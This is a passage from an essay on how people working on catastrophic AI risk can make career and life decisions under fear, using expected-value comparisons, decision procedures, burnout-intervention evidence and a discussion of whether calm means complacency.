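Incident reporting does best, lowering Mara's estimate from 80% to 79.985%. Even this small reduction would save 1.2 million lives on average if the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The same arithmetic can make a person feel guilty about buying cocoa, and it rests on guesses, so Mara should use it to compare projects, not to decide whether she deserves an evening off.

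If a colleague persuades Mara that the risk is 40%, and the risk reduction she expects from each project falls by half, incident reporting is still the better choice. The colleague's argument would matter more if it affected the projects differently. For example, if Mara expected dangerous AI in two years, the detection method, which needs four, would come too late.

Despair and wishful thinking could both lead her to the wrong project. After a bad week, she might decide that governments never listen and cut her estimate of incident reporting's chance of success from 30% to 3%. Its expected reduction would fall to 0.0015 points, and detecting deception would look nearly seven times better. If she rounded both projects down to zero, she would have no reason to choose either. Or she might wishfully raise her estimate of the detection method's chance of success from 5% to 20% because the work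 is exciting. Its expected reduction would then be 0.04 points, more than twice that of incident reporting.

Mara can protect herself by estimating ranges and looking for comparable cases, such as how often similar reporting rules have passed. If she thinks the detection method has a 2% to 10% chance of success, its expected reduction is 0.004 to 0.02 points. That range includes the figure for incident reporting, so the choice is close, and she could reasonably take the job she would do better.

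Rodriguez stays hopeful by thinking about the worlds in which her work could matter and accepting that she can't help in the others, which fits this calculation. Mara might put a 50% chance on catastrophe being unavoidable, 40% on the outcome still being open, and 10% on the world being safe whatever she does. If three quarters of the open cases end badly, the total risk is her 80%. She can sensibly plan for the open cases as long as she remembers that their probability is 40% and doesn't keep adding convenient assumptions.

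### A procedure for difficult decisions

No one has tested the following steps together on people who work on catastrophic risks. Some have experimental support from other settings, and others are based only on experience.

1. Record the estimate and the reasons for it before discussing them. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked students factual questions and showed some of them other people's answers. Those students' answers became more alike, and the students became more confident, without the group becoming more accurate. A written record also lets a person check later whether new evidence or only a friend's certainty changed their mind.

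2. Separate the estimate from the mood. Mara could write down how anxious she feels from 0 to 10 beside each estimate, and repeat the estimate on a better day. If it moves from 80% to 65% without any new reason, she has learned that it is less precise than it felt. The experiments on fear and risk estimates support the concern, but nobody has shown that this diary corrects the bias.

3. Set conditions for changing plans in advance. Mara might decide to leave the reporting project if no legislator has agreed to sponsor the rule within nine months. She would then have a standard that she chose before she was tired, disappointed or attached to the work. This step rests on experience alone.

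4. Ask for disagreement from people who know the subject. In *Optimistic assumptions, longterm planning, and cope*, a person describes working on a puzzle with careful models and estimates, feeling very productive, and getting the wrong answer. A study partner who used thought experiments got it right. It helps to ask several people for their reasons, because Salamon saw newcomers hand their career decisions to someone at a respected organisation whom they had picked almost at random. The support for this step is also experience alone.

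5. Limit news checking. Greenberg reads one news story a day and suggests that people in AI choose a few trusted sources. He compares constant checking to a friend who is afraid of flying and studies the weather before every trip. The friend never learns that flying is safe, only that it is safe after hours of checking. There is some experimental support from social media. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, which slightly improved their well-being but also left them knowing less about the news. People whose jobs depend on AI news therefore need a replacement, such as a weekly summary from a colleague.

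6. Protect sleep and rest. Many experiments show that lack of sleep impairs attention. The case for other kinds of rest comes more from experience. Greenberg advises replacing a restless hour on social media with something that is also restful, such as a walk, because replacing it with work leaves the need for rest unmet. Even Yudkowsky, who deliberately burned himself out to some degree when he thought the odds were better, wrote in 2022 that he was taking some time off.

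7. Postpone irreversible life decisions where waiting is cheap. Pace spent half an hour of his 20th birthday party presenting his life plan to ten friends, and noticed only a week later that it contained no way of coming up with alternatives. A person who expects catastrophe at 80% also has a one-in-five chance of needing a pension. Some decisions can't wait indefinitely, including whether to have children, so it makes sense to set a date for deciding. This step rests mainly on experience, though the stress experiments give some reason to avoid choosing while upset.

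### Peer groups, therapists and better jobs

Staff and volunteers at the non-profit Rethink Wellbeing run the best-known organised programme for this community. Participants meet in small groups, guided by a trained peer, to practise cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead estimated a gain of four to eight productive hours a week, based on earlier groups of effective altruists in general. The organisation planned to focus more on AI safety in its next round.

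The operations lead didn't mention a control group, so we can't tell from the figure how much the programme helped. People tend to seek help when they are doing unusually badly. Someone who normally manages 36 productive hours a week might sign up in a month when they manage 30, then appear to gain six hours just by returning to normal. People may also overestimate their progress after investing weeks in a programme, and those who benefit least may drop out before the final survey.

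Trials in medicine suggest that programmes to reduce burnout have modest effects. Panagioti and colleagues (2017) pooled 20 comparisons from controlled studies of such programmes for doctors and found an average effect of d = 0.29. Changes to the organisation, such as lighter workloads and better schedules, had a larger effect (d = 0.45) than programmes aimed at individuals, such as training in mindfulness or coping skills (d = 0.18).

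Doctors differ from AI safety researchers in many ways, but the comparison gives employers a reason to change working conditions as well as offer therapy. They could give fellows longer contracts, tell them earlier whether funding will continue, and stop expecting replies at midnight. An engineer from another safety-critical industry suggested regular meetings between people who handle similar problems at different organisations. The engineer had attended such meetings to solve technical problems, but had also felt less alone with those problems as a result.

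Testing these ideas within AI safety would be difficult because the field is small. A trial would need about 485 people in each of two groups to reliably detect an effect of 0.18, which is nearly everyone in the estimated 1,100 full-time positions. An effect of 0.45 would need only about 78 per group if researchers could assign individuals at random, but changes to working conditions usually affect whole teams, so the trial would need more people. Rethink Wellbeing could still learn something by pooling results over several rounds and asking a random subset of applicants to wait a few months. It would have to weigh that against the drawback of delaying help, since it says it has trouble reaching people who might benefit.

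Therapists who know the field may be easier to talk to. Greenberg notes that a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, examining the evidence for a frightening thought, can go badly when the client has already spent years studying that evidence. A therapist who understands this can move on to sleep, guilt or relationships. But no trial has compared specialist therapists with good general ones, so someone who can't find a specialist has little reason to put off treatment.

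It is also unclear whether there are too few specialists. One directory lists about 80 therapists and coaches who serve effective altruists. A coach who had worked with the community for nearly five years had received only about a dozen inquiries outside conferences. Yet one person anxious about AI didn't find the existing directories very helpful when looking for a therapist. Better matching of clients with existing specialists might therefore achieve more than training new ones.

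### Whether calm is complacency

Rodriguez raises the main objection to this advice, that if the world is in grave danger, a calm person may not have understood the situation. She finds this somewhat persuasive, because fear seems proportionate to the danger and she relies on it to motivate her to work.

Greenberg replies that fear prepares people for brief, drastic action, but preventing a catastrophe takes years. Even an Olympic athlete who cared only about winning would rest. He asks Rodriguez to imagine a dial that controls how much fear she feels, an idea he borrowed from the psychologist David Burns. She says she would turn it far down, though not to zero.

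Some historical evidence supports the reply. The antinuclear activists in Fiske's review thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, which was more than most people did but far from constant terror. The stress experiments also give little reason to think that more fear would improve a researcher's decisions. But more anxious people take part in more climate activism on average, so a campaigner who becomes much calmer should check whether they have also become less active.

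Calm people can be complacent. Bengio may have felt calm during the years when, by his own account, he played down warnings about AI. Whether people keep to the conditions they set is therefore a better test than how they feel. Suppose an employee at an AI company writes in January that she will resign if it releases a model that fails the company's safety tests. In June it releases one, and she stays because she decides the tests were too strict. She may have found a real flaw in them, but if she can't explain it to an informed critic, she is probably being complacent, whether she decided calmly or in a panic.
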